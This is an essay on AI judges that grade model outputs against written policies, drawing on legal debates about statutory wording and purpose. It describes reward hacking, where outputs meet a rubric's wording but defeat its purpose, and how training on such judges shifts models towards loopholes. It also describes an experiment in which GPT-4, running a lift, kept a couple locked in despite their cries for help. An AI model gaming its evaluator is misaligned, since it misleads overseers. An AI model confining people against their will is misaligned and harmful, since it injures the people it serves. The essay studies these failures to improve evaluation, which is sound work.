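# Training and testing AI judges to catch outputs that satisfy a rule's wording and defeat its purpose

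## What the judge has to recognise

Companies and researchers use large language models as judges of what other language models produce. A judge decides whether an output complies with a policy, which is a set of written rules, or scores how well it complies. Each rule has a purpose, which is whatever its author wants it to achieve or prevent. An output can meet every condition in a rule's wording and still defeat that purpose, and a judge that checks only the wording will pass it.

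In May 2026 a researcher on an AI safety programme described a small example, found while checking thirty verdicts by hand. A user had asked about subject X, and the model under test had answered about something else. The judge correctly wrote in its explanation that the response failed to address the query, but passed it anyway, because its guideline was to look for false claims about X and the response made no claims about X at all. Adding a line to the guideline that requires an answer about X would fix this case, but the judge would be just as likely to miss the next problem the guideline doesn't cover.

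### What a judge receives and returns

A judge needs at least two inputs, the policy and the output to be checked. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two freely downloadable models that take a policy and a piece of content, and return a conclusion with the reasoning behind it. A developer can rewrite the policy without retraining the model. Older safety classifiers instead learn from thousands of labelled examples and are never given the policy that the labellers followed.

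*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at the image-sharing company Pinterest. The model receives the content, a policy description reviewed by subject experts, and a prompt, and it returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level. Some judges also return feedback on how to improve the text, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists as an output alongside the verdict and the explanation.

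Many policies are rubrics, lists of written criteria that the judge scores one by one. For example, each item in HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical answers, has a criterion, a positive or negative point value, and a mark for whether the response met the criterion (*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

A judge can take a rule's purpose into account only if the policy states it or the judge can infer it. The other rules the judge sees also affect its verdict. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compared judges' verdicts on the same scenarios when they saw a rule alone and when they saw it within a full set of rules. Almost all the verdicts that changed were more lenient with the full set. One of the rules judges applied more leniently was OpenAI's instruction that its models respect the letter and spirit of what users ask.

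Judges have three main uses, and mistakes have different consequences in each. The first is as a filter, which checks a model's outputs before they reach users. OpenAI runs an internal tool of this kind on its image generator and its video model Sora 2, checking outputs step by step and blocking unsafe ones as they form. If the judge misses a violation (a false pass), the violation reaches the user, and if it marks an acceptable output as a violation (a false flag), someone loses a legitimate picture.

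When a judge grades a benchmark, people cite the resulting numbers. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results, against 41,180 criteria from physicians' rubrics, with a separate request for each criterion. Nobody rereads that many verdicts, so any systematic error the judge makes ends up in the published figure.

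The third use is as a source of reward in training, where errors compound. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual scheme. The judge marks each criterion 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, the reward is the fraction passed, and training pushes the model towards whatever earns more. In the paper's simplest example, a response names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the capital, so the response earns full reward. In another example, the rubric asks for a definition of convergence but doesn't specify what a correct definition contains, so a wrong one earns credit. Earning a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure is called reward hacking, and training rewards a model for finding such gaps and returning to them.

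### Four combinations of wording and purpose

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, used a restaurant sign reading "No dogs allowed" to show how a rule can cover too much or too little. Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, added a backstory in which a dog had run about barking and the owner banned dogs to keep customers from being disturbed. With the purpose stated, we can judge whether a visit violates the rule's wording, its purpose, both or neither. The four visits below follow the version in Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*.

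| Who comes in | Breaks the wording? | Defeats the purpose? | Name of the case | Verdict from the words alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man with an unruly dog | Yes | Yes | Plain violation | Violation |
| A blind man with a trained guide dog | Yes | No | Technical breach | Violation |
| A man with an unruly monkey | No | Yes | Loophole case | Pass |
| Colleagues having dinner, no animals | No | No | Clean output | Pass |

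The answer about the wrong subject and the answer that put Paris in Asia are the same kind of case as the monkey. Both met the written conditions, but the rule's author would have wanted to exclude them.

Only the middle two rows distinguish a judge that applies a rule's wording from one that applies its purpose, and people disagree about both rows. In a study by Struchiner and colleagues, 48% of the volunteers shown the guide dog case said that the dog broke the rule. Schauer gives a reason for treating the two rows differently. An official who admits the guide dog narrows the rule, while one who turns away bears and pigs extends it to things its author never mentioned, which seems to claim more authority. He concedes that this contrast depends on how one ranks the two kinds of official error. Courts have also long disagreed about such cases.

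Someone has to decide which standard is correct before a judge can be scored. The calculations below use the rule's purpose as the standard, so passing the monkey is a false pass and flagging the guide dog is a false flag.

### A thousand outputs

Suppose a judge checks 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are clean, 60 are plain violations, 25 are loophole cases and 15 are technical breaches. The numbers are invented, but the proportions are plausible in that most outputs raise no issue and most violations are obvious.

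A judge that reads only the words is 96% accurate but doesn't catch any of the loopholes. It correctly passes the 900 clean outputs and flags the 60 plain violations, but it wrongly passes the 25 loophole cases and flags the 15 technical breaches.

The 96% is a poor measure of the judge, because nearly all of it comes from the clean outputs. A judge that passed everything without reading would be right on 915 of the 1,000. A judge that handled all three difficult groups perfectly but flagged 5% of the clean outputs would make 45 mistakes and score 95.5%. Anyone choosing between the two on accuracy would pick the judge that scored 96%, even though it misses every loophole.

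A test with 250 outputs of each kind changes the picture. The wording-bound judge is right on the clean outputs and the plain violations and wrong on the rest, which comes to 50%. That figure gives away that something is wrong, though it does not identify the fault. The judge that passes everything also gets 50%, since it is right on the clean outputs and, by accident, on the technical breaches. Separate scores tell them apart at once:

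| Kind of output | Reads only the words | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 100% |
| Plain violation | 100% | 0% |
| Loophole case | 0% | 0% |
| Technical breach | 0% | 100% |

The balanced test shows what a judge can recognise, but not how often the judge will be wrong in use, because real traffic does not contain the four kinds of case in equal numbers.

### Which way the count errs

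The researcher who reported the wrong-subject case concluded from it that if a judge systematically favours a rule's wording over its purpose, every failure rate it reports is a lower bound on the true rate, and if it favours the purpose, the reported rate is an upper bound. If this were true, a reader who knew which way a judge leaned could treat its figure as a bound without checking any verdicts.

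The wording-bound judge's count can exceed the true number of violations, so it isn't a reliable floor. The counts above do fit the claim, because the judge flags 75 violations (60 plain violations and 15 technical breaches) when the true number is 85 (60 plain violations and 25 loophole cases). But if there were 10 loophole cases and 30 technical breaches, with the clean outputs and plain violations unchanged, the judge would report 90 violations when the true number was 70. Its accuracy would still be 96%.

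Plain violations appear in both totals and cancel, so the reported count minus the true count equals the technical breaches minus the loophole cases. The claim fails when technical breaches outnumber loophole cases. With 20 of each, the judge reports the right total but gets 40 outputs wrong. The other half of the claim fails in the same way. If wording is the correct standard, a judge that follows purpose overcounts in the first set of numbers (85 instead of 75) and undercounts in the second (70 instead of 90).

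The guideline in the original case probably did produce an undercount. A rule that asks only about false claims produces few technical breaches, because a false claim about X is nearly always a real failure, but it allows many loopholes, because a response can fail in many ways without stating anything false. A broad ban tends to produce more technical breaches and allow fewer loopholes. The rule's scope therefore matters as much as the judge's leaning.

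Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general relation, which covers judges that err for any reason. They state it for the share of correct answers. For violations it becomes:

reported rate = r × v + f × (1 − v)

Here v is the true share of violations, r is the share of violations that the judge flags, and f is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags by mistake. The first term leaves out the violations that the judge misses, and the second adds its false flags. Whether the judge overcounts or undercounts violations depends on v as well as on its error rates. In the paper's illustration, a judge accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. It overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it above that. The wording-bound judge in the first set of counts misses 29% of violations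 and wrongly flags 1.6% of acceptable outputs. If those error rates stayed fixed, it would undercount violations when they made up more than about 5.3% of outputs, and overcount them below that.

Violations are usually rare on a large platform, so false flags can make up a large share of what a model flags. Dobi and colleagues give the example of a policy that one view in a thousand violates. If the model wrongly flags one acceptable item in a thousand, about half of its flags are mistakes, and the measured violation rate is nearly double the true one. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts to reduce false flags while still catching a minimum share of violations.

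A judge that misses most violations causes the opposite problem. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitoring transaction agents in live use caught roughly a fifth of the failure patterns. On one dataset it reported no failures, but without human labels, a reader cannot use that result to put any limit on the true failure rate. The paper also treats any rate above zero from such a weak judge as an undercount, which requires assuming that false flags are rare. A judge that catches 20% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable outputs will report a 10% violation rate when there are no violations.

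Comparisons with human graders have found AI judges both too lenient and too strict. *BLUEX v2* (2026) found that, on open questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, the judge's most common mistake was to credit a criterion that people had marked as unmet. In *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how AI agents respond to computer break-ins, the judges were slightly stricter than a security expert. These measures of overall agreement don't show how many of the lenient errors involved loopholes.

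The usual remedy is to have people label a sample, estimate r and f from it, and solve the equation for v. Lee and colleagues recommend this, with a confidence interval that allows for the size of the sample. On the first set of counts, this method recovers the true 8.5% exactly. But r is an average over plain violations, which this judge always catches, and loophole cases, which it always misses, so r changes when the mix changes. In the second set of counts, the judge reports 9% and the true figure is 7%. Correcting with the error rates from the first set gives 10.7%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 9%.

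If a judge applies only the rule's wording, a model trained on its rewards is penalised for plain violations but not for loophole cases, so training shifts the model towards loopholes. Suppose that training on the first set of counts turns 40 of the 60 plain violations into loophole cases and changes nothing else. The judge's count falls from 75 to 35, which looks like a large improvement, but the true number of violations is still 85.

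## How courts read a rule by its words and by its purpose

For centuries, courts have had to choose between a rule's wording and its purpose, and they have recorded their reasons on both sides. Textualists hold that a court should apply a rule according to the meaning of its words, while purposivists hold that it should carry out the rule's purpose. Neither camp has won, but the dispute has produced working tests for conduct that meets a rule's wording and defeats its purpose. Most of these tests come from tax law, where large sums can depend on the exact words.

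### Why rules misfire

Schauer traces the problem to how people make rules. To prevent something, a rule's author picks a feature that anyone can recognise and that usually accompanies it. Because the two don't always occur together, the restaurant's ban on dogs excludes the guide dog but allows the monkey. More detail helps with the cases the author can foresee, but every added term is another generalisation that can fail in the same way.

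The owner could instead tell the staff to turn away anything that disturbs customers. Each waiter would have to decide what counts as a disturbance, some would decide badly, and customers could not know in advance whether they would get in. Schauer argues that a rule gives no more guidance than its purpose alone if people set the rule aside whenever the two conflict. Anyone who wants the advantages of a rule has to accept some wrong results, and the two camps disagree largely about how many to accept.

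### The two readings

In *Heydon's Case* (1584), the English Court of Exchequer set out what lawyers call the mischief rule. Under this rule, courts should ask what the law was before an act, what "mischief" that law had failed to prevent, what remedy Parliament chose, and why. They should then read the act to suppress the mischief, along with any "subtle inventions and evasions" for continuing it.

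*Riggs v. Palmer* (1889) concerned a loophole in New York's statutes on wills, which made no exception for murderers. Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather to stop him changing a will that favoured Elmer. The will was valid, but the state's highest court refused to let Elmer inherit because it could not believe that the legislature meant to reward murder. The dissent answered that the legislature had listed the ways of revoking a will, and murder by an heir was not one of them.

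In *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States* (1892), a New York church had hired an English clergyman despite a federal act that forbade bringing foreigners into the country under contract to perform "labor or service of any kind". The Supreme Court accepted that the act's words covered the hiring but excused it, because Congress had been trying to stop the import of cheap manual labour. Textualists regard the decision as a mistake, because the act's list of exceptions included actors, singers and lecturers but not clergy.

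The best-known example in this debate is a rule against vehicles in a park. The English philosopher H.L.A. Hart used it in 1958 to argue that general words have a core of settled meaning and a fringe of doubtful cases. The rule plainly excludes cars, but the word "vehicle" does not settle whether it excludes roller skates or toy cars, so a court has to choose in those cases. Lon Fuller of Harvard replied that even the core depends on purpose. His example was a working army truck that local people want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it isn't obvious that the rule keeps it out.

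Fuller also imagined a rule against sleeping in railway stations and two men arrested under it. One was a passenger who had fallen asleep sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. The other had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger broke the rule's wording, but if the rule is meant to stop people using the station as lodgings, it was the man with the blanket who defeated its purpose.

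Henry Hart and Albert Sacks gave purposivism its standard American form in *The Legal Process* (1958). In their view, a court should presume that reasonable people with reasonable aims wrote the statute, decide what purpose to attribute to it, and interpret the words to carry out that purpose. But the court may not give the words a meaning they will not bear. Under this limit, a rule against dogs in a restaurant does not exclude a monkey, because no ordinary use of "dog" covers a monkey. An AI judge that catches every loophole case therefore goes further than Hart and Sacks allowed courts to.

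In *Reading Law* (2012), the textualists Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner ask how a reasonable reader, fully competent in the language, would have understood the text when it was issued. They use purpose to choose between readings that the words allow, but they take that purpose from the text itself, state it as concretely as they can, and do not let it override the words.

John Manning's *What Divides Textualists from Purposivists?* (2006) concludes that both groups read words in context but prioritize different contextual evidence. Textualists prioritize evidence about how a reasonable person would use the words in that setting, while purposivists prioritize evidence about how a reasonable person would deal with the problem behind the law. The difference matters only when the two kinds of evidence conflict, and courts often try to respect both. In a 1934 tax case, the US Supreme Court held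 that courts must follow unambiguous language even when this causes hardship, but also that following the letter without regard to the rest of an act and its history will often defeat the act's purpose.

Manning's distinction helps sort an AI judge's mistakes. A competent textualist could reject the wrong definition of convergence, because it is arguably not a definition of convergence. But even a careful reading of the criterion about France's capital would not catch the answer that put Paris in Asia. The judge could avoid the first mistake by reading the criterion better, but to avoid the second it would need to know the criterion's purpose or have a new criterion.

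### Gregory v. Helvering

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned a company, United Mortgage, that held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell those shares and keep the proceeds herself. If United Mortgage had handed her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. The tax act exempted shares that a person received in a corporate reorganisation. It defined a reorganisation to include any transfer of assets to a company that the transferor or its shareholders controlled immediately afterwards.

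On September 18 Gregory set up the Averill Corporation. Three days later United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all its own shares to Gregory. On September 24 she dissolved Averill, took the Monitor shares and sold them for $133,333.33. Averill did no other business. She reported a capital gain of about $76,000, on which she owed much less tax than she would have on a dividend.

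Gregory's transaction met every element of the statutory definition, and the Board of Tax Appeals ruled for her. The Second Circuit reversed in *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934). The court conceded that a more detailed statute leaves less room for interpretation, but reasoned that facts that fit the dictionary definition of each term do not prove that Congress meant to cover the transaction.

In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court agreed with the appeal court. The justices did not hold Gregory's wish to pay less tax against her, because a taxpayer may reduce or avoid tax by any means the law permits. They asked whether what she did, apart from the tax motive, was "the thing which the statute intended". They found a transfer with no business purpose, carried out through a company that existed for six days.

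Those who read statutes by their words and those who read them by their purpose can both cite this decision. The court appealed to the statute's intent, but it also relied on the phrase "in pursuance of a plan of reorganization", which it read as meaning a plan to reorganise a business.

### Three tests for avoidance

After *Gregory*, American courts developed what they call the economic substance doctrine. The Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* describes the tension it was meant to handle: detailed tax rules let people predict what they will owe, but courts may deny a benefit even to a transaction that satisfies the literal requirements. Congress put the doctrine into the tax code in 2010, as section 7701(o). A court applies it in this order:

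1. Decide whether the doctrine is relevant to the transaction, in the same way as if Congress had never passed the section.
2. Ask whether the transaction meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its effect on federal income tax.
3. Ask whether the taxpayer had a substantial purpose for it, again apart from federal income tax.

The transaction must pass both steps 2 and 3 to keep its tax benefit. Those steps test whether the transaction had real effects and real reasons, not whether it served the purpose of the tax rule that the taxpayer used. Real effects and reasons usually accompany proper use of a rule, but not always. For example, Congress offers some tax credits to get people to do things they would not otherwise find worthwhile. Courts therefore have to consider the rule's purpose at step 1, and they disagree about how.

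The outcome of the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026) depended on that disagreement. Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, had found a mismatch in the 2017 tax act that let certain earnings of a foreign subsidiary escape US tax if the subsidiary had no US shareholder on the last day of its tax year. The company carried out a plan called Project Soy over four days in December 2018. Three steps among related companies created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper. In the fourth step, an affiliate sold the subsidiary to Liberty Global's British parent. The company then used the untaxed earnings to claim a deduction that eliminated a $2.4 billion gain on the sale.

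Liberty Global admitted that the first three steps failed both substantive questions. It argued only that the doctrine was not relevant to a transaction that complied mechanically with the code. The majority held that the doctrine is relevant whenever a taxpayer uses the code mechanically to obtain "a benefit not intended by Congress". The majority also assessed the four steps as one transaction, because companies could otherwise protect any scheme by adding ordinary business steps to it.

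Allison Eid, dissenting, objected that this reading gives the word "relevant" no effect. She would apply the doctrine only where the tax provision uses a term that depends on economic reality or motive, such as "loss" or "indebtedness". In a further order in August 2026, *Liberty Global v. United States* (2026), the full court declined to rehear the case, with three judges in favour of rehearing. Eid pointed out in that order that the US Tax Court had also treated relevance as a separate question in 2025.

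European Union law puts the purpose of the rule into the test itself. Halifax, a British bank, could recover little of the value added tax on its costs, because most of its services were exempt. According to isurv's *Halifax plc v Customs & Excise Commissioners*, it inserted several parties and transactions between itself and its builder in order to recover the tax on new call centres. In 2006 the Court of Justice of the European Union set two conditions for finding such a scheme abusive. With the starting point written out, there are three steps:

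1. Confirm that the transactions formally meet the conditions in the tax rules.
2. Ask whether they produce a tax advantage that would be contrary to the purpose of those rules.
3. Ask whether objective factors show that obtaining the advantage was their essential aim.

In *Halifax plc etc v Commissioners of Customs and Excise*, the court also said that the ban on abuse does not apply where the activity may have some explanation other than the tax advantage. If the scheme is abusive, the tax authority restores the position that would have existed without the abusive transactions.

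The United Kingdom adopted a general anti-abuse rule in the Finance Act 2013. It is more cautious than the other two:

1. Decide whether it is reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was one of the main purposes of the arrangements.
2. Look at all the circumstances, including whether the results fit the principles and policy behind the tax provisions, whether the steps are contrived or abnormal, and whether the arrangements are meant to exploit a shortcoming in the provisions.
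3. Ask whether entering into them "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action".

Lawyers call step 3 the double reasonableness test. Even if a tribunal thinks an arrangement is unreasonable, it must also find that nobody could reasonably disagree. The tax authority bears the burden of proof, and the tribunal must take account of published guidance and any opinion from an independent advisory panel. The rule therefore catches only clear abuse and lets through some avoidance that a court might stop if it interpreted the law by its purpose.

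### Applying a test to a model's output

Suppose a policy for research summaries requires every factual sentence to cite one of the supplied documents, so that readers can check it. A model returns twelve factual sentences that all cite document 4, which is a table of contents. A judge that reads only the policy's words passes the summary because every sentence cites a supplied document.

Under the *Halifax* test, step 1 gives the same result, since the summary formally complies. At step 2, the advantage is the pass mark. The rule is meant to let readers check claims, and a table of contents supports none of them, so a pass would be contrary to that purpose. Step 3 depends on what anyone can observe in the output, which helps because a judge cannot see what a model was aiming at. Twelve unrelated claims cite the same document, which contains no facts, while other supplied documents that do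 support the claims go uncited. The citations have no evident use except to satisfy the rule, so the summary fails.

Suppose that document 4 is a long report that supports eleven of the twelve sentences. The repeated citation then has an ordinary explanation, so the judge finds no abuse at step 3, but the reader still can't check the twelfth sentence. Tax courts ask about aims because people do business for many reasons and are entitled to pay less tax along the way. An AI judge scoring an output has no such reason to excuse an accidental failure. The answer about the wrong subject was useless to the user whether or not the model had learned to exploit the guideline. The judge could base its verdict on step 2 alone and record the result of step 3 separately for developers who want to know whether the output is a case of reward hacking.

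The courts' remedy may be the most useful part for AI judges to borrow. In both *Halifax* and *Liberty Global*, the court removed the artificial steps and applied the existing tax rules to what was left. Section 7701(o) provides a way to find those steps, by considering what they would be worth apart from the tax. The summary's citations would be worth nothing if nobody were grading them, so an AI judge would strike them out and grade the summary again. Its twelve sentences would then have no citations, which plainly violates the written rule, so the judge would not need to invent a new one.

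This works only when the output contains something artificial to remove. The answer that put Paris in Asia has no such part, so a judge must compare it directly with the rule's purpose.

### Objections to reading for purpose

There is no single correct way to state a rule's purpose. A restaurant's ban on dogs prevents barking, keeps customers comfortable and keeps the restaurant in business. A barking dog must leave if the purpose is read narrowly as preventing barking, but it might stay if the purpose is read broadly as keeping the restaurant in business and the dog's owner spends enough. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, finds the same problem in AI training. Anthropic's researchers tested the single principle of doing what is good for humanity and noted that it leaves the interpretation to the model.

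Purposivists reply that the evidence rules out most possible purposes. The sign's purpose can't be one that lets the barking dog stay, because that dog is why the owner put up the sign. They add that judges have similar freedom when they choose what a rule's words mean. *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) reports that critics consider textualism's principles malleable enough to support any outcome. The purposivists' reply is convincing when we know what prompted a rule, but much less so for a principle such as fairness.

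Legislation is also a compromise, and legislators may have limited a provision on purpose. In her *Liberty Global* dissent, Eid lists several aims that the tax code balances against revenue, including efficiency, fairness and ease of administration. A court that extends a provision to serve one aim may upset the balance legislators struck with another. Company policies also balance competing aims. A policy that bans instructions for making a poison but allows general chemistry accepts some risk in exchange for usefulness, and an AI judge told only to prevent harm would flag both.

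Purposivists answer that legislators leave some gaps in a statute as part of a bargain and others by mistake, and that a court can look for evidence of which kind it is dealing with. The Tenth Circuit majority accepted that Congress can grant benefits to transactions with no economic substance, citing a special type of export company as an example. It found no sign of such a grant in the 2017 act, and Liberty Global did not argue on appeal that there was one. Textualists can still say that Congress, not a court, should correct Congress's mistakes.

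When someone faces a penalty, the strongest objection to reading a rule by its purpose is fair notice. People can read a rule's words before they act, but they can't know which purpose a court will later find behind them. Preng, Webber and Vasquez (2026) explain in *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention*, for example, that a transaction that fails the economic substance test attracts a 20% penalty, or 40% without adequate disclosure, and that good faith is generally no defence.

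Purposivists reply that the people who design such schemes are seldom surprised. Liberty Global's tax staff had a name for the mismatch, and they went ahead after learning that the Treasury might close it retroactively. Courts had been disregarding empty transactions since *Gregory*. This answers the objection for deliberate schemes, but not for someone who followed the wording innocently, whom the UK's double reasonableness test protects. For AI judges, the force of the objection depends on how the judge is used. Someone whose picture is blocked by a filter has a claim to know the rule beforehand. When a judge supplies reward in training, nobody has relied on the wording in that way, although developers still need to predict its verdicts to correct the policy.

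Finally, a court may present its own aims as the legislature's. Eid wrote that the majority's approach gives the government "a blank check" to attack any transaction it dislikes. Purposivists answer that textualists also make choices, when they pick a dictionary or decide how much context to read, and that a court which states a purpose gives others something to check. That is a good reason to make an AI judge name the purpose it relied on, in words that the policy's author can accept or reject. But a court or a language model can rationalise its decision, so stating a purpose makes this error easier to find without preventing it.

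### Lenity and absurdity

Courts limit both literal and purposive readings. The rule of lenity limits purposive readings by giving the accused the benefit of the doubt when a criminal statute remains ambiguous. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the government charged a man who had transported a stolen aeroplane across state lines under an act on stolen motor vehicles, which it defined to include any "self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because "vehicle" in everyday speech suggests something that moves on land, and the Court would not extend a criminal law to aircraft just because a similar policy might apply to them.

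The absurdity doctrine limits textual reading by letting courts depart from a statute's words when following them would produce an absurd result. In *United States v. Kirby* (1868), prosecutors charged a sheriff with obstructing the mail because he had arrested a mail carrier on a murder warrant. The Supreme Court refused to apply the statute to him. Scalia and Garner accept the doctrine only for results that no reasonable person could approve and that a court can correct with a simple change to the text. Manning argued in *The Absurdity Doctrine* (2003) that textualists should give it up because it relies on the same guesses about intent that they reject elsewhere.

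Lenity and the absurdity doctrine both favour the accused, since courts use the first to let some loophole cases through and the second to excuse some technical breaches. Lenity mostly doesn't apply to tax avoidance because the taxpayer usually just pays the tax that was due, though the 40% penalty is hard to square with that reasoning. A developer could copy this pattern by having an AI judge favour the wording when its verdict suspends a user's account, and the purpose when it only withholds a reward. The pattern is a poor guide for a filter against dangerous material, where one false pass may do far more damage than many false flags.

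### Decided cases as a guide to purpose

Caputo argues that decided cases can show what a rule means in new ones. "No vehicles in the park" becomes definite as courts decide whether it covers particular vehicles, and each decision needs something like a rule to show which of its facts mattered. The essay draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who holds that lawyers reason by analogy from settled cases and can agree on an outcome without agreeing on the deeper reason. One person may want motor scooters kept out of the park for safety and another for quiet. They don't need to agree on one statement of the rule's purpose, which makes the problem of generality somewhat less serious.

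Sunstein concedes a difficulty, which is that any two cases are alike in countless ways. Researchers at the University of Washington tried to identify the likenesses that matter. In one of their cases, a user wanted a legal strategy for a mobile game company. Legal experts compared five possible AI responses and explained what would have changed their preference, such as many of the players being minors. A language model then generated versions of the case that varied these details, and members of the public judged them. If the verdict changes when only the players' age changes, age matters. Caputo objects that the experts' choice of features narrows the result. Caputo's essay proposes, but does not test, using cases to fill in the meaning of written principles, with the public judging how the principles apply.

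An AI judge could use a file of decided cases for each rule. Each case would include the verdict, the reason for it, and the fact that would have reversed the verdict. For the citation rule, the file might hold the summary that failed because it cited a table of contents, and the one that cited a long report and passed on the eleven claims the report supported. With only the verdicts, a judge might conclude that the fault lay in the type of document. If the file also records that a reader must be able to find the claim in the cited source, the judge can apply that reason to a dead link or to a 900-page document cited without a page number.

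The file would also preserve mistakes. If someone had stored the pass given to the answer about the wrong subject, later verdicts would have repeated the error. Legislatures can overturn a line of court decisions by passing a new law, and a policy's owner would need a similar power to remove a stored case.

*Liberty Global* shows how much precedent can leave open. Congress told courts to decide relevance as if section 7701(o) did not exist, which sent them back to the older cases. The majority and the dissent both started from *Gregory*. The majority read it and the decisions that followed as a rule against benefits that Congress did not intend, while Eid, in dissent, read them as a rule about tax provisions whose words depend on economic reality. She also relied on *Cottage Savings* (1991), where the Supreme Court allowed a loss that a bank had timed purely for tax reasons, because the loss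 was real. Ninety years of decisions were thus consistent with two rules that gave opposite answers on Project Soy. An AI judge's file of precedents can also support both verdicts, and the useful output is then a report saying so, so that the policy's owner can decide which verdict to add to the file.

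## Writing the policy so that a judge can apply its purpose

Congress left the central question in *Liberty Global* to the courts, but whoever writes the policy for an AI judge can settle more in advance. The author can state each rule's purpose, tell the judge how to read the rule, rank the criteria that may conflict, and describe the cases that should go to a person.

### The purpose beside the rule

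A judge that doesn't know why a rule exists has to guess, and a purpose stated in very general terms is little help. In an example from *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 operated an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, one of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. A couple asked to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus, and GPT-4 shut them in the lift for their own safety. It kept the doors closed even after the researchers added that eight hours had passed and the couple had been shouting for help.

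A more useful statement names what the author wants to achieve or prevent, and for whom. "So that customers can eat without animals disturbing them" excludes the monkey from the restaurant and probably admits the guide dog. The statement should also record what the author chose not to prohibit. The policy on poisons, for example, could explain that it allows general chemistry even though a few readers might misuse the information. Courts can look for such evidence in committee reports and debates, but He and colleagues point out that the constitutions developers use in training come with no such record.

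OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, has a preamble that sets out the company's goals, such as preventing serious harm. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI wants the preamble to settle doubts about how the detailed rules apply, and doesn't want its models to pursue the goals directly. It also explains why OpenAI doesn't simply tell models to be helpful and safe. If that were the only rule, the model would decide what to refuse, and people would have no text to argue about.

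But if the judge can use the purpose only to settle doubts, it will still let the monkey in. An author who wants the judge to catch loophole cases has to add that the purpose can extend the rule beyond its words.

### How judges read a rule without instructions

He and colleagues measured how much judges disagree when nobody tells them how to read a rule. They took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in May 2023. The original rules asked a model to choose between two responses, for example by picking the one that most supports freedom and equality. They rewrote each rule as a requirement for a single response, such as "Your response must support and encourage freedom". They then drew 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT, and asked five freely downloadable models whether the chatbot's response complied. To limit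 computation, they tested all 56 rules on 1,000 of the conversations and only the five most disputed rules on all 5,000.

Their measure of disagreement is entropy. With two possible verdicts, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the share of judges that find the response compliant. Entropy is 0 when the judges are unanimous and 1 bit when they split evenly. Five judges can't split evenly, so their maximum is a 3–2 split, which gives 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322 = 0.97 bits. A 4–1 split gives 0.72 bits, so a single dissenter already produces about three-quarters of the maximum.

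For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. The most disputed rule required the response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination. On this rule, the judges were unanimous in 6% of conversations, and the average entropy of their verdicts was 0.81 bits. These figures imply that about half of the conversations produced a 3–2 split, so replacing one judge could often have reversed the majority's verdict.

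Much of this disagreement may come from doubt about whether a rule applies, rather than from hard moral questions. Suppose the chatbot has explained a spreadsheet formula. One judge could fail the answer because it never mentions equality, and another could pass it because nothing in it goes against equality. The original rule avoided this problem because it compared two responses, and two explanations of a formula would tie. He et al. note that constitutional training doesn't check whether a rule applies to a given case. A rule's author can easily remove this doubt by stating when the rule applies and whether a response that doesn't touch on its subject complies.

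### What changes when the policy names a way of reading

The researchers next gave the judges twelve strategies for reading a rule. Narrow, based on textualism, tells the judge to apply the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at the intention behind them. Broad, based on purposivism, tells the judge to address the problem the rule was designed to solve, even if that means departing from the text. The other ten come from the canons in Scalia and Garner's *Reading Law*. One treats anything the rule doesn't cover as outside it, and another treats every list as complete.

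To find out how the models read rules by default, the researchers checked which verdict the uninstructed judge matched in conversations where Narrow and Broad disagreed. All five models leaned towards Broad on average, but the lean varied. Most models read a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly, and a rule on minimising existential risks broadly. If a policy leaves out the instruction, how the judge reads each rule therefore depends on the choice of model.

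The lean towards Broad doesn't show that these judges catch loophole cases. People in ordinary chats seldom try to exploit the wording of such rules, and the measure counts a Broad verdict the same whether the judge excused or flagged the response.

Naming a strategy usually reduced disagreement. The table gives the average entropy for the five most disputed rules:

| What the rule requires | No strategy | Narrow | Broad | Lowest of the twelve |
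|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 (treat lists as complete) |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 (Broad, or make the parts compatible) |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 (make the parts compatible) |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 (give every word an effect) |
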